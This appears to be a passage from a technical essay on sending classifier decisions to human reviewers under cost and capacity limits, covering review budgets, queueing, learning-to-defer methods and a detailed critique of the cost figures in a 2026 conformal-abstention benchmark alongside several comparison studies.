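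Their formula for two equally common, bell-shaped classes shows how the benefit of each extra review shrinks. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, the error rate without deferral is 15.9%. Deferring 20% of cases lowers the error rate among the remaining cases to 9.8%, and deferring half lowers it to 4.0%. Out of 100 cases, the first 20 reviews prevent about eight errors and the next 30 prevent about six.

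The exact control assumes that no two cases tie. In the worked batch, a budget of 150 reviews covers C and leaves 50 for the 250 cases in B and D, which come next and all have the same saving. The system has to pick 50 of those cases at random.

The number of reviews also varies by chance from day to day. If 1,000 independent cases arrive in a day and each has a 10% chance of being sent to review, the number of reviews has a standard deviation of about 9.5 and would exceed a budget of 100 on almost half of all days. Aiming for an average of 85 reviews reduces that to about one day in 25. If the cases can wait until the end of the day, the team can stay within the budget by ranking them all and reviewing the top 100.

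Resetting the bar every day keeps the workload steady but can hide a change in the cases. When a new scam raises many scores, the bar rises while the number of reviews stays at 100, so the system leaves out cases that it would have sent to review a week earlier. The team should therefore track the bar, which is an estimate of the shadow price.

### A limit or a quota

With a limit of 400 reviews, the team stops at 350 and the batch costs 240. With a quota of 400, the team must also review 50 cases from A or E. Each adds 0.40 to the cost, for a total of 260. As the quota grows, the cost of the batch falls and then rises, reaching 500 when the team reviews every case.

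Published comparisons often use quotas. In one set of tests, Yu and colleagues require every method to send exactly 10%, 30% or 50% of days to review, even when some of those reviews lose money. They point out that the same methods would do at least as well if these percentages were upper limits. Denis and Hebiri's rule also fixes the review rate exactly, so it can select cases that aren't worth reviewing.

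A quota makes more sense when the reviewers are on salary. If their time has no other use, one more review costs almost nothing, and the team should set C_rev near zero. Reviewing a case in A or E in the batch then saves up to 0.10. If the reviewers could do other useful work, a review still costs the value of the work it displaces.

Reviews can also be valuable for the labels they produce, which the expected saving doesn't include. A team can reserve a few reviews for collecting labels and use the rest on the cases with the highest expected saving.

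### When cases arrive over time

A daily total isn't enough when decisions can't wait until the evening. Reviewers keep up only if

arrivals per hour × share deferred < reviewers × reviews per reviewer per hour

Suppose 200 cases arrive each hour with the same make-up as the worked batch, and six reviewers can each finish 12 an hour, or 72 in total. Deferring groups B and C creates 60 reviews an hour, and deferring D as well creates 70, so the reviewers can keep up either way. But if B grew from 20% to 22% of arrivals, deferring all three groups would create 74 reviews an hour, and the queue would grow by two cases an hour.

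The waiting time rises sharply before that point. Under the standard formula for random arrivals and random review times, the average wait is about three minutes with B and C, and 28 minutes when D is added. With D, about a third of cases wait more than 30 minutes, which is how long a daytime hold on Pix lasts.

Reviewing D saves 0.10 per case, or 1.0 an hour, but it also adds about 1,765 minutes of waiting each hour, spread over all the cases in the queue. If a minute of delay costs more than about 0.0006, roughly a thousandth of the cost of a review, reviewing D costs more than it saves. The expected saving per case in D leaves out most of this delay because it falls on other cases.

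A team can limit delays by leaving some review capacity unused, or by raising the threshold for review as the queue gets longer. The right threshold depends on how much harm waiting causes. A held payment inconveniences the customer, and a harmful post that stays online reaches more people.

### Deferral in content moderation

Social platforms can review only a small share of their posts. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook figures from spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. According to the paper, platforms typically use fixed thresholds on predicted harm to decide which posts to review.

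Two simple policies fail in their model, where one post arrives in each period and a single reviewer finishes a review in half of the periods on average. If the system never defers, every post incurs the full expected loss from an automatic decision. If it defers every post, the queue grows by about one post every two periods, until reviews come after most people have seen the post. Under both policies, the loss above the best achievable level grows in proportion to how long posts stay relevant.

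One proposed admission rule accounts for the queue. For each type of post, it calculates the expected harm of the better automatic decision over the post's lifetime and multiplies that by a constant. It sends the post to review if the result is at least the number of posts of that type already waiting. With one type of post, a lifetime of 100 periods and an expected harm of 0.5 per period, the lifetime harm is 50 and the constant is 0.1, so the rule sends a post to review when five or fewer are waiting.

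The queue length serves as the shadow price. The longer the queue, the larger the gain from reviewing a post must be for it to enter the queue. The team doesn't need to forecast arrivals or staffing. When a reviewer is free, the rule picks the post type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, and takes the oldest post of that type.

Lykouris and Weng prove that the excess loss under this rule grows only with the square root of the longest lifetime, and that no fixed deterministic policy can improve on that rate. The proof assumes reviewers make no mistakes. It also compares the rule with an idealised benchmark, so it doesn't show how much a particular platform would save.

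The rule depends on the expected harm of each type of content, which the system estimates from reviews. In the paper's example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but videos stay relevant for a much shorter time. The text queue is always longer, so reviewers never reach a video. The system therefore has no labels for videos, estimates their harm at zero and leaves them online. Treating unknown types optimistically, as if reviewing them were especially valuable, doesn't help, because the videos enter the queue but never reach the front.

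Their fix is to reserve one review slot for a post whose type the system can't yet classify reliably, and to review that post first. A fraud team could do the same with a new payment type, using very few reviews.

### Several reviewers with different skills

When reviewers differ, the team has to decide who sees each case as well as which cases to defer. Sending each case to the best available person can waste that person's time. Suppose a senior and a junior analyst can each take one more case, and the expected savings are:

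| | Senior | Junior |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Case 2 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Sending case 1 to the senior analyst and case 2 to the junior one saves a total of 0.55. Swapping them saves 0.85. The senior analyst is better at both cases, but the difference matters much more for case 2.

DeCCaF, the method of Alves and colleagues, makes these choices for a whole batch at once. It has three parts:

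- A classifier estimates the probability that a case is positive.
- A second model estimates the probability that each analyst would decide the case correctly. It needs only one analyst's decision per past case, because a single model covers the whole team.
- A solver assigns every case to the classifier or to an analyst, given how many cases each analyst can take in that batch.

The review limits enter only at the last step, so the team can change them for every shift without retraining. Alves and colleagues also train the classifier on all cases instead of specialising it in those it is likely to decide itself. A specialised classifier would do badly when half the analysts are away and it has to decide cases they would normally review.

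They tested the method on synthetic bank-account applications and report that it lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In five of six scenarios, it did significantly better than a method that gives each case to the highest-rated analyst with room left. In the other scenario, it did no better than random assignment.

The nine analysts were simulated, and each received roughly a tenth of the alerts. The classifier received the rest, so the analysts handled about 90% of them. The results are therefore evidence about how to divide work among analysts, but they provide little evidence about how to choose 100 cases out of 1,000 for review.

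The method as the paper describes it works for deciding one case at a time but can give scarce reviews to the wrong cases. It accounts for costs by giving costly cases more weight in training, and the solver then maximises the sum of the resulting probabilities of a correct decision. With the costs of the worked batch, the weighted probability of being positive is 0.39 in group B and 0.71 in group C. A perfect reviewer would raise the weighted probability of a correct decision by 0.39 in B and 0.29 in C, so the solver would send B to review first. The batch would then cost 285 instead of 265.

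The team can correct this by multiplying each probability by the case's average weight, p × C_FN + (1 − p) × C_FP. The gains are then 0.60 in B and 0.80 in C, which are the expected costs the reviews avoid.

Alves and colleagues use a general solver and found little benefit in running it for more than 60 seconds. The computation is easier than their approach suggests when every case takes one slot. It is then a transportation problem, which ordinary linear programming solves exactly.

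The solution also gives each analyst a shadow price. In the example with two analysts, any price between 0.10 and 0.40 for the senior analyst's slot produces the better assignment, with case 1 going to the junior analyst and case 2 staying with the senior one.

Some methods set a fixed cost in advance for using each expert. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the cost of the expert's errors, and changes the training so that the system doesn't neglect specialists in favour of one popular expert. Its experts are models, so it doesn't need to account for staff shortages. Alves and colleagues object that fixed costs don't suit human teams, whose availability changes from shift to shift. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Nguyen, Do and Carneiro that controls how work is distributed and allows for missing decisions from some experts.

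*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024) combines these workload limits with conformal prediction. It builds the prediction sets from similarity scores and treats an empty set as a sign that the case is unfamiliar. Estimates of which analyst would do well are unreliable for such cases, so they go to the analyst with the best average record who still has room. The solver assigns the remaining cases as in DeCCaF.

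If more cases have empty sets than the training data would suggest, the system gives them less weight and chooses the coverage level together with the assignments. The workload limits therefore help determine how unusual a case must be to go straight to a person. Pearson reports lower costs than the rival methods in tests that included synthetic fraud data, particularly when the data changed over time.

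Assigning cases by skill can mislead managers, because the best analyst may get the hardest cases and end up with the worst error rate. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. Managers can fairly compare error rates on those cases, and the decisions provide new data for estimating each analyst's skill.

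## The 15-dataset benchmark that reports savings from conformal abstention

In July 2026, Singh and colleagues published a benchmark that tests the conformal abstention rule on real data and includes a cost for each review. They report that the rule costs 39% less than the cost-based cut-off. Their coverage results are convincing, but their cost figures are inconsistent with one another, and adding the cost of reviews to their main table removes almost all of the saving.

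The benchmark uses 15 public tabular datasets. The smallest has 937 satellite image patches, 5.3% of them oil spills, and the largest has 284,807 card payments, 0.17% of them fraudulent. Singh and colleagues train seven kinds of model on each dataset, including logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting. They use each model's probabilities raw, corrected by Platt scaling (which fits an S-shaped curve), and corrected by isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function). Running each of the 315 combinations on ten random splits of the data gives 3,150 runs.

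The miscoverage level is 0.10 throughout. The costs are illustrative, since a missed positive costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1 on every dataset, including one where a "positive" is a person earning more than $50,000 in the 1994 US census.

Singh and colleagues name five baselines:

- a default cut-off at a probability of 0.5
- the cost-based cut-off, which is 1/11 at these costs
- marginal conformal sets
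- a confidence rejector
- a rejector based on conformal risk control

### Coverage of the rare class

Marginal sets covered 30.5% of the rare class on average, and class-conditional sets covered 92.2%. Marginal sets did worst on the most imbalanced data, covering 7.6% of faulty software modules, 4.0% of dangerous seismic events in mines and, with gradient-boosted models, less than 1% of truck failures. Their rare-class coverage was low with all seven models because they use a single threshold, which is determined mostly by the common class.

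The class-conditional thresholds rest on very few cases in the smaller datasets. Singh and colleagues set aside 20% of each dataset for calibration, which gives them about ten oil spills and 15 faulty software modules to calibrate on. With ten positives and α = 0.10, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. If the random split doesn't keep the classes in proportion, about three in ten calibration sets would contain eight or fewer oil spills, too few for the system to clear any case.

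The paper recommends smoothing the scores or pooling similar classes when a calibration set has fewer than 50 rare cases. By my count, five of its 15 datasets fall below that number, and the paper doesn't report using either remedy.

### The cost claims

Singh and colleagues report that when each review costs 0.5, a "cost-controlled" version of the class-conditional rule has an average cost per case of 0.313, compared with 0.510 for the cost-based cut-off and 0.682 for the default cut-off. They also report that their rule beat the confidence rejector (p ≈ 10⁻⁷²) and the risk-controlled rejector (p ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴).

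The p-values are so small partly because there are so many runs. Each dataset accounts for 210 of them, and those runs reuse the same cases, so they provide little evidence about how the rule would do on a new dataset.

They also don't show how much money the rule saved. Singh and colleagues give no costs for the two rejectors and don't report the confidence threshold or risk limit they used. Either rejector could do badly because its setting sent too many or too few cases to review.

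### The break-even review cost

Singh and colleagues derive a formula for the highest review cost at which the conformal rule still beats the cost-based cut-off. Let π be the share of positives and r the share of cases deferred. FPR is the share of negatives that a rule flags automatically, and FNR is the share of positives that it clears automatically. The formula is:

break-even C_rev = [(1 − π) × C_FP × (FPR of cut-off − FPR of conformal rule) + π × C_FN × (FNR of cut-off − FNR of conformal rule)] / r

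The numerator is the cost of the errors that deferral avoids, averaged over all cases. Dividing it by r gives the avoided cost per review, so deferral lowers the average cost if a review costs less than that.

In the worked batch, class-conditional sets at α = 0.10 defer groups B and C. Errors cost 295 under the cut-off and 95 under the conformal rule's automatic decisions. The 300 reviews therefore avoid 200 in error costs, so the break-even cost is 0.67 per review.

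This is an average, so some reviews can lose money even when the rule saves money overall. A review avoids a cost of 0.60 in group B and 0.80 in group C. If each review costs 0.65, the rule saves 5, but reviewing only group C would save 15.

The formula also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. To allow for mistakes, you subtract the average cost of reviewer errors per deferred case from the break-even. If reviewers get 5% of cases wrong, that cost is about 0.10 in the batch, and the break-even falls to 0.57.

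### Adding the reviews to the bill

Singh and colleagues don't publish the calculations below, but the inputs come from their paper. Their main table gives each method's average cost without stating the review cost behind it. The cost-controlled rule defers 71.9% of cases and has an average cost of 0.021. At 0.1 per review, the lowest positive price they mention, the reviews alone would cost an average of 0.072 per case, which is more than the reported total.

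The column therefore seems to count only automatic errors. A rough estimate supports this. Positives make up 11.2% of cases on average across the 15 datasets, and the rule's sets miss 2.3% of the positives. At a cost of 10 each, those misses would add about 0.026 per case, close to the published 0.021.

The totals in the last column include 0.5 for each review. APS and RAPS, two other conformal methods, add labels to the set, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability passes a threshold. RAPS also penalises large sets.

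| Method | Rare-class coverage | Share deferred | Published cost | Reviews at 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based cut-off | 80.0% | 0% | 0.340 | 0 | 0.340 |
| Marginal sets | 30.5% | 12.5% | 0.413 | 0.063 | 0.476 |
| APS | 55.6% | 19.8% | 0.380 | 0.099 | 0.479 |
| RAPS | 48.7% | 15.7% | 0.444 | 0.079 | 0.523 |
| Class-conditional sets | 92.2% | 38.3% | 0.143 | 0.192 | 0.335 |
| Cost-controlled sets | 97.7% | 71.9% | 0.021 | 0.360 | 0.381 |

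The plain class-conditional rule costs 0.335, compared with 0.340 for the cut-off with no reviewers, a saving of less than 2%. The cost-controlled rule costs 12% more than the cut-off. Marginal sets, APS and RAPS would cost more than the cut-off even if reviews were free.

The break-even formula gives a review cost of about 0.51 for the plain rule and 0.44 for the cost-controlled rule. Compared with the plain rule, the cost-controlled rule defers an extra 33.6% of cases and avoids a further 0.122 in errors, or 0.36 per extra review. On these averages, the cost-controlled rule is the cheapest of the six methods if a review costs less than 0.36. The plain rule is cheapest between 0.36 and 0.51, and the cut-off is cheapest above 0.51.

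At 0.5, a reviewer error rate of 2% would be enough to make the plain rule more expensive than the cut-off, although Singh and colleagues write that their savings survive error rates of up to 18%. The plain rule saves only about 0.005 per case and defers 38.3% of cases, and each reviewer mistake costs at least 1.

Yu and colleagues found something similar on their river data once they included the cost of reviews. Two hand-made rules that sent 55% and 75% of days to review cost 0.814 and 1.244 per day, respectively, while an automatic cost-based threshold cost 0.596.

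### Two different costs for the cut-off

The cut-off's cost is 0.340 in the table but 0.510 in the text. The cut-off never sends cases to human review, so the cost of a review can't explain the difference.

A cost of 0.510 is high for a rule that uses a trained model. A team with no model could choose the lowest-cost option for each dataset from clearing, flagging or reviewing every case. At the benchmark's costs, it would clear every case in the card fraud, truck and mammography datasets and review every case in the other 12, at an average cost of about 0.43 per case over the 15 datasets.

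The most likely explanation for the gap between 0.340 and 0.510 is that the threshold was set in different ways. Singh and colleagues describe it in one sentence both as tuned to minimise cost on calibration data and as fixed at 1/11. The two would nearly agree if the probabilities were calibrated, but a third of the runs use raw probabilities, for which a fixed value can be far from the best threshold. Tuning on labelled cases could produce the 0.340, and the fixed value could produce the 0.510.

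If so, 0.340 is the fairer figure. The conformal rule sets its thresholds on labelled calibration cases, and Yu and colleagues argue that two rules are comparable only if both receive the same calibration data. A team with those labels could also use them to tune an ordinary threshold.

The paper's break-even review cost fits a cut-off figure of 0.510 better than 0.340. The break-even cost is 0.82 when a missed positive costs 5 and rises with that cost, so it should be above 0.82 when a missed positive costs 10. For the plain rule, using 0.340 gives a break-even cost of only 0.51, whereas using 0.510 gives 0.96.

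However, 0.96 is above the ceiling of 0.91 for calibrated probabilities, and at a miss cost of 50 their 4.35 is above the ceiling of 0.98. A badly placed cut-off would explain both results.

### The truck failures and the other case studies

In the Scania air-pressure data, one of the 15 datasets, 1.7% of trucks have the fault. Singh and colleagues report that class-conditional sets covered 89.8% of the faults. Adding cost-controlled abstention sent 34.1% of cases to technicians and cut the expected cost by 65.3% compared with the cut-off.

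At 0.5 per review, those reviews alone cost about 0.17 per truck. Labelling every truck healthy also costs 0.17 per truck, because 1.7% of trucks would each incur a cost of 10. At that review price, the rule therefore can't cost less than labelling every truck healthy, even if it makes no automatic errors.

For 0.17 to be a 65.3% reduction, the cut-off would have to cost at least 0.49 per truck, as much as flagging half of all the healthy trucks. Models with no reviewers have done much better on the same data. At the benchmark's costs, the errors of the top three entries in the Scania (2016) contest come to between 0.034 and 0.040 per truck, less than a quarter of the review bill.

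Even at the contest's ratio of 50 to 1, the winner's cost per truck was 0.062 times the cost of a false alarm, well below the 0.17 for reviews.

The claimed saving would make sense if it counted automatic errors but not reviews, as the main table appears to do. Read literally, the sentence gives 34.1% as a share of the ambiguous cases, which would contradict the method because the stated rule sends every ambiguous case to review.

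The same problem is worse in the card fraud dataset. Clearing every payment costs an average of 0.017 per payment, so at 0.5 per review, a rule that reviews more than about 3.4% of payments costs more than having no fraud system. Singh and colleagues don't report a separate deferral rate for this dataset.

They report a smaller saving, 13.6%, for a dataset of Taiwanese credit card clients, 22.1% of whom default, but they don't give the costs behind it. If the cut-off costs more than 0.58 per client, reviewing every client, at 0.5 each, would be cheaper than their rule. The cut-off could plausibly cost that much, since flagging every client would cost 0.78 per client.

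The third case study is about predicting which hospital patients will be readmitted within 30 days. The rule's prediction sets covered 94.9% of readmissions, and the rule deferred 24.1% of patients, but Singh and colleagues report no cost. A rule could reach the same coverage by automatically flagging most patients, at a cost of 1 for each false alarm.

### What "cost-controlled" could mean

As the paper defines it, the cost-controlled rule is the ordinary conformal abstention rule and does not depend on the costs. It should therefore produce the same prediction sets and defer exactly as many cases as the plain class-conditional version.

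The main table lists cost-controlled sets and plain sets as separate methods. The cost-controlled sets hold 1.71 labels on average, compared with 1.36 for the plain sets. Almost all the extra deferrals come from sets that contain both labels, as would happen if the miscoverage level were well below 0.10.

One explanation is that the code searches for the α with the lowest cost and that the table's run used a review cost of zero, which Singh and colleagues list among the values they tested. When reviews are free, deferring more cases adds no cost, so the search would tend towards the smallest α available. This is a guess, and it conflicts with their statement that α stayed at 0.10 throughout.

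The headline cost of 0.313 can't come from the run in the table either. At 0.5 per review, that cost allows at most 62.6% of cases to be deferred, even with no automatic errors, but the table has 71.9%. The plain class-conditional rule is a better match. With reviews included, it costs 0.335 on average over all the models. That is 34% less than the higher figure for the cut-off, not far from the reported saving of 38.6%. The headline saving may therefore come from comparing something close to that rule, with reviews included, against a poorly placed cut-off.

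A second table, on the effect of probability calibration, seems to mix the two ways of counting. It lists the plain rule's costs for three families of models, and eight of the nine costs are between 0.109 and 0.182. The ninth, for logistic regression with isotonic regression, is 0.351. Subtracting 0.5 for each of its reviews leaves 0.119, which is close to the other two isotonic rows, so this row probably includes the cost of reviews and the others don't.

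The same table also contradicts the text on isotonic regression. According to the text, isotonic regression lowers deferral on random forest models by 6.8 percentage points. In the table, deferral for random forests and the closely related extra trees rises from 26.2% to 41.3%. Isotonic regression could cause such a rise because it fits a step function, which gives many cases the same score, and a conformal threshold that lands on a step has to include all of them. If each review costs 0.5, isotonic regression would raise the total cost in all three model families, although it lowers the published error cost for the tree-based ones.

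Singh and colleagues give a GitHub address for code that they say reproduces every table and figure. Running it with the review cost printed beside each result would settle most of these questions. As of early October 2026, the paper seems to have no corrected version or published reply.

### No test with a fixed number of reviews

The abstract claims savings "under realistic human review budgets", but the experiments vary only the price of a review. No run limits how many cases the reviewers can take.

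The paper addresses limited review capacity in theory. It models the reviewers as a queue, adds a cost for delay, and proposes raising α until the deferral rate fits the limit. With one α for both classes, the deferral rate can jump past the rate a team needs, as it did in the worked batch with a budget of 100.

The benchmark's deferral rates would also be hard to staff. If 200 cases arrive each hour and a reviewer finishes 12 an hour, the plain rule needs seven reviewers. The cost-controlled rule sends 144 cases an hour to review, so it needs at least 12 reviewers. A staff of 12 would have almost no spare time and a long queue.

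A team that can review 5% or 10% of its cases can't tell from these results which rule to use. The only method in the main table that defers close to 10% of cases is marginal conformal prediction, at 12.5%, and it costs more than the cut-off even without counting the cost of reviews.

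## Tests in which simpler rules did as well or better

Other tests from 2026 are less favourable to conformal abstention than Singh and colleagues' headline figures. In two of them, one on passport photographs and one on river temperatures, a simple threshold rule matched or beat the more elaborate method.

### Passport photographs

A passport photograph must meet requirements such as open eyes, even lighting and no sunglasses. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova used BioGaze, an open-source program that gives a pass or fail on 14 of these requirements and also outputs seven measurements and indicators, such as head angle. For each requirement, they trained a small logistic regression on all 21 outputs to score how likely a photograph is to violate it. Deferring here means asking the applicant for another photograph, so no human reviewer is involved.

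The test images come from TONO, a set of synthetic photographs of 275 invented people. Most of them appear in several kinds of faulty photograph, so each person's photographs all went into just one of the training, calibration and test sets. Otherwise the same face could have appeared in both the calibration and test sets and made the coverage look better than it was.

The study compared seven strategies over five such splits. Two of them, BioGaze's own verdicts and the logistic classifier alone, never defer. Chow's rule used a confidence threshold tuned to defer about 10% of cases. The asymmetric rule used the two thresholds with the lowest error cost, at 10 for a missed violation and 1 for a false flag, among pairs that deferred about 10%. The other three, all at α = 0.10, were marginal conformal sets, class-conditional sets and randomised APS, in which a random draw determines whether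 the last label goes into the set.

| Strategy | Compliant checks flagged | Violations passed | Violations flagged (recall) | Deferred | Cost per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioGaze alone | 14.5% | 4.5% | 95.5% | 0% | 167 |
| Logistic classifier alone | 4.8% | 6.3% | 93.7% | 0% | 90 |
| Chow's rule | 2.7% | 3.9% | 80.0% | 9.6% | 101 |
| Asymmetric two-threshold rule | 1.5% | 4.8% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 85 |
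| Marginal sets | 3.5% | 4.9% | 80.8% | 7.4% | 105 |
| Class-conditional sets | 3.9% | 3.9% | 87.8% | 10.4% | 116 |
| Randomised APS | 2.6% | 3.8% | 89.0% | 7.2% | 87 |

Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova don't report an overall cost, so the last column is calculated from their rates and the costs in the worked batch (10, 1 and 0.5). One check in 14 is a violation, because every test image breaks exactly one criterion.

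Chow's rule and the class-conditional rule let through the same share of violations. Chow's rule flagged fewer compliant photographs and deferred slightly fewer cases, so on these averages it is cheaper whatever the three costs are. At 0.5 per retake, the class-conditional rule also costs more than the logistic classifier with no deferral. It would be cheaper than that classifier only if a retake cost less than about 0.25.

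The class-conditional conformal rule had higher recall than Chow's rule, 87.8% against about 80%, because it rejected more violations outright. Recall here counts a deferred violation as undetected. Chow's rule sent about 16% of violations back for a new photograph, and the conformal rule sent about 8%. The system accepted none of these photographs, so the difference in recall is not evidence that the conformal rule is safer.

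A deferral cost of 0.5 probably makes all the deferring rules look better than they should. An applicant whose good photograph is wrongly rejected has to take another one, and so does an applicant whose case is deferred. The cost of deferring is therefore close to the cost of a false alarm, which is more than a review can be worth.

The asymmetric rule's result is weaker evidence for tuning than it seems, because in 27 of the 70 fits no pair of thresholds came close enough to the 10% target and the rule used a fixed band from 0.4 to 0.6 instead. It also passed more violations than the class-conditional rule, 4.8% against 3.9%, though this gap is smaller than the asymmetric rule's standard deviation between splits of 1.2 points. If the gap is real, the class-conditional rule has the lower expected cost once a missed violation costs more than about 59.

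Most of the improvement came from the logistic classifier, which cut false flags from 14.5% to 4.8% without deferring anything. Part of that reduction depends on each image having exactly one fault, whereas real photographs can have several. With only one fault per image, a fail on one criterion means the other 13 are probably fine. When the classifiers were given only their own criterion's verdict and the measurements, the reduction in false flags shrank from 67% to 26%.

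The class-conditional rule did achieve its intended coverage. Over ten splits, its sets contained the true label for 89% to 92% of violations on every criterion. Marginal sets averaged 81%, and only 37% on posterisation (flat bands of colour). The figures for the tuned rules pool all 14 criteria, so they could hide a bad result on one criterion. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova recommend the class-conditional rule when an authority has to state its miss rate in advance and defend it to an auditor, and a tuned rule when the aim is the fewest false flags for a given number of retakes.

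An authority with a limit on retakes would have trouble using the class-conditional rule, because it deferred at least about 10% of checks at every α tested. Chow's rule, tuned to a 5% target, deferred 4.9% and still had fewer false flags (3.5%), though it passed slightly more violations.

### Fourteen guarantees at once

Each image has 14 prediction sets, and each set may leave out the true label 10% of the time. If the errors were independent, all 14 sets would contain their true labels for 23% of images (0.9¹⁴). The measured figure was 27%.

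The standard remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of guarantees, so each set gets α = 0.10/14, about 0.7%. A class then needs at least 139 calibration cases for a finite threshold. The most common violation had between 93 and 143, depending on the split, so its threshold was nearly always infinite. As a result, almost every set included "violation" and every image needed a retake. Marginal sets pool the two classes, so they had about 820 calibration images and a finite threshold, but they still required retakes for 96% of images.

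The correction isn't needed to keep out photographs with faults. The system accepts a photograph only if "compliant" is the sole label in all 14 sets, so one with a fault gets through only if the set for that fault is wrong. The class-conditional guarantee already limits this to 10% on average.

A guarantee for each criterion also doesn't show that the system would accept good photographs. In one split, it rejected 942 of 994 test images, deferred 52 and accepted none. The only images in TONO that meet all 14 criteria are 69 in which the head is too large, a fault the criteria don't cover, and the system rejected 68 of those. The same difficulty arises when software reads documents. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) points out that well-calibrated scores for single tokens (pieces of text) don't automatically give a calibrated probability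 for the whole document.

### River temperatures

Yu and colleagues' salmon-river classifier predicts whether the Columbia River at The Dalles is above 18°C. They trained it on days before 2011, used 2011 to 2014 for calibration and tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards, with costs of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review.

Here, a learned risk model estimates the probability that the classifier is wrong, and the cost rule uses that estimate to choose the days for review. Conformal prediction supplies only one of the model's six groups of signals. That group contains the score of the predicted label and whether the prediction set holds both labels. The other groups include confidence and distance from the training data.

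| Rule | Days reviewed | Cost of reviews per day | Cost of errors per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 31.0% | 0.310 | 0.106 | 0.416 |
| Learned risk model | 44.0% | 0.440 | 0.127 | 0.567 |
| Automatic cost-based cut-off | 0% | 0 | 0.596 | 0.596 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

These totals assume that reviewers never make mistakes. The learned model reviewed more days than Chow's rule, yet more costly errors remained. Two learning-to-defer methods did even worse, with costs of 1.048 and 1.310 per day, both higher than the cost of reviewing every day.

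The learned model ranked errors better than confidence did. It rated a randomly chosen wrong prediction as riskier than a randomly chosen right one 88.9% of the time, compared with 86.9% for confidence. But the cost rule's threshold for predicted-safe days is a 1% risk of error, and the model had only 1,195 days, with about 98 errors, from which to learn where the risk crosses that level.

Yu and colleagues also report that the learned model costs 78.4% less than automation. Their automated baseline is a classifier that acts on every prediction at a cut-off of 0.5 and costs about 2.6 a day. The learned model costs about 5% less than the automatic cut-off in the table.

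The test data contain few costly events, so none of these differences is very reliable. One missed warm day adds 0.083 to a rule's average daily cost over the 1,208 days. If Chow's rule had missed two more, it would have lost its advantage.

### The same test on other classifiers

The result depended on the classifier. The learned risk model had a lower cost than Chow's rule with six of 12 other off-the-shelf models. With a classifier deliberately made overconfident, the daily cost was 1.478 for Chow's rule and 0.566 for the learned model.

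The learned model has an unfair advantage over Chow's rule because it is trained on labelled errors, while Chow's rule uses the raw probabilities. Yu and colleagues therefore added a simpler method that uses the same labels but only corrects the confidence, separately for predicted-warm and predicted-safe days. It also beat Chow's rule on six of the 12 classifiers. Its average cost was 0.008 a day lower than the learned model's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the learned model's improvement over Chow's rule therefore probably comes from recalibration. With the main classifier, removing any one group of signals from the learned model, including the conformal group, never raised the cost.

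An even simpler model, which used only the month, was right on 94.1% of days, compared with 92.7% for the underlying classifier, which wasn't given the date.

When every method had to review the same share of days, no way of ranking the days was best at every share. A rejector trained directly on the weather and river data was best when 5% to 10% of days were reviewed, Chow's rule at 15% to 20%, and a selective-classification rule at 30% to 50%.

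### New rivers

The test then moved to ten other river stations, where the classifier was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days. As a fallback for unfamiliar data, the learned system sets the risk of error to at least 50% for any day that is further from the training data than 95% of the training days were. Because a false alarm counts as 3 and a review as 1, that risk is always enough to trigger a review.

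The fallback flagged every day at every station for review, at a cost of 1 a day. This was the lowest cost of any policy tested at eight of the ten stations, and a learning-to-defer method had the lowest cost at the other two. Chow's rule reviewed between 8% and 36% of days and never had the lowest cost, because it relied on confidence scores that were no longer very informative.

The advantage at eight stations depends on perfect reviewers with unlimited time. With reviewers who were right 95% of the time and a fixed review quota of half the days, the learned system cost 1.773, Chow's rule 1.778 and full automation 1.865. With a quota of 30%, learning to defer did best, at 1.694.

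Automation cost 1.865 a day at the new stations. Missing a warm day on just 1.9% of days would account for all of that, so nearly all the errors there must have been false alarms. Several of the stations never passed 18°C in the test months, so a rule that called every day safe would have cost nothing there. Nobody could have known that on the first day, but one season of temperature readings would have suggested it. The comparison doesn't include such a rule.

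### Lung nodules

*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) tests a confidence rule on 955 lung nodules. A language model reads a written description of each nodule, judges whether it is malignant and gives its confidence. Platt scaling turns this into a probability of malignancy. If the probability is between 0.22 and 0.78, the case goes to a second model trained on the scans. This is Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.78. The test does not use conformal prediction or human reviewers.

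Calibrating the model's confidence with Platt scaling, while keeping the same threshold, raised the share of cases the system decided without referral from 65.5% to 76.5%. It also halved the calibration error. The F1 score was about the same, at 0.878 and 0.882. F1 combines the share of malignant nodules found with the share of malignant calls that are right.

This doesn't show that calibration picked better cases to refer. Platt scaling preserves the order of the scores within each fold of the data, so a different pair of cut-offs on the raw confidence would have referred exactly the same nodules in that fold.

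Islam and colleagues did not assign a cost to a referral. The best language model alone correctly diagnosed 83.0% of nodules, and the combined system 86.9%, which is about 37 more correct diagnoses for 224 referrals, or about six referrals per additional correct diagnosis. The second model alone reached 85.1%, and a hospital would have to train it whether it used that model alone or the combined system. The researchers chose the threshold using the same pooled predictions on which they reported results, so the combined system's figure is probably a little too high.

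### Tests that the more elaborate method won

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) reports the opposite result from the river study. It covers content moderation by language models and counts the cost of every case passed to a person. It compares a learned model that predicts when the language model's verdict is wrong with three plain rules based on the language model's own probabilities. In five comparisons on posts with images, the learned model cost $22 to $45 in total, and the cheapest plain rule cost $32 to $80. The learned model also passed fewer cases to a person, 7% to 27% compared with at least 23% for any plain rule.

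The likely reason is that language models can be confidently wrong when a policy is ambiguous or evidence is missing. The learned model also uses the language model's flags for these problems, and removing the flags raised its cost. This resembles the river test with the overconfident classifier, where a second model could correct the overconfidence.

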